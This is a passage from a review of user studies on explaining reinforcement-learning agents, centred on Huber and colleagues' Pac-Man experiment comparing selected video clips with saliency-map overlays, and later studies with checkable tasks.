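Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested this with 133 people recruited online for *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), a separate study from Huber's benchmark of perturbation maps. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the ordinary game reward, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it.

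Each participant saw short, five-clip video summaries of the agents. For half the participants, the researchers chose the clips at random. For the other half, an algorithm chose varied moments when the choice of action mattered, measured by the gap between the two highest Q-values. Half of each group also saw relevance propagation maps as a green overlay.

Participants selected the objects that mattered most to each agent and described its strategy. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them, earning a bonus if they picked the better player.

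| Clips | Maps | Better agent chosen | Score for selecting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| Selected | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| Selected | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

Well-chosen clips helped much more than maps. Adding maps produced no statistically significant improvements, though they seemed to help people choose the better agent from random clips (p = 0.062) and describe strategies from selected clips (p = 0.088). When maps were added to the selected clips, more people noticed that the agents relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man.

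With random clips, maps roughly halved the score for selecting objects. The researchers tested only for improvement and got p = 0.965, so a test for harm would have given about 0.035. This is weak evidence from one of many comparisons, but it suggests that maps that don't help users may harm their performance.

Some of the users' trouble came from reading the maps. In a pilot study, the map of an agent that had not yet learned what was important highlighted many areas, and some people thought the agent was good because it seemed to consider more information. Fewer than a third of the participants' justifications mentioned the green overlay. People with AI training did better with maps when comparing agents, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

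Huber and colleagues found that the maps also changed little depending on which action they were supposed to explain. Training people to read the maps could not fix this flaw.

The earlier *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) compared saliency maps with reward decomposition, which splits an agent's expected reward into named parts, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies. Huber and colleagues report that reward decomposition significantly improved people's descriptions of the agent, with or without saliency maps, but that maps alone again had only a marginal effect (p = 0.086).

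### User studies since 2024

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers often do not test explanations on people at all, or ask only for opinions, such as how confident a participant feels. Zuo and colleagues, for example, asked participants whether a map was reasonable and matched their own understanding of the game, and a "yes" is evidence only that the map is plausible. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to test what people can do with an explanation.

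Several newer studies set tasks with checkable answers:

- In *xSRL* (2024), 270 people answered questions about agents in a navigation task. For unsafe agents, they were right 48% of the time with explanations of single decisions, 60% with explanations of overall behaviour and 60% with both. For safe agents, the figures were 69%, 74% and 77%.
- *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to receive explanations or none, and asked them to identify what had caused an agent's failures.
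- In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants predicted what would happen a few steps later in a strategy game.
- In *ReShap* (2026), participants used a readable version of an Atari agent's policy to work out its next action.

The *xSRL* result agrees with Huber and colleagues' finding that people learn more from an overview of behaviour than from explanations of individual moments, although the two studies used different tasks and explanations.

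*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) compares types of explanation more directly. The researchers trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four goals, one of them irrational from a human point of view. Participants saw one explanation of an agent's decision, such as a SARFA map or a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training, and tried to identify its goal. The researchers knew the right answer because they had chosen the goals.

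This is a good test of usefulness for debugging, but it could underrate a faithful saliency map. In Huber and colleagues' study, the maps mostly highlighted the area around Pac-Man, whichever reward the agent was trained on. If the agents did rely on that area, the maps were faithful even though they could not reveal the agents' goals.

None of these studies tested the weights of a built-in attention layer. A study that did could also show some participants maps from a different agent. If those maps helped as much as the agent's own, the benefit would come from having something highlighted and not from information about the agent in the attention weights.
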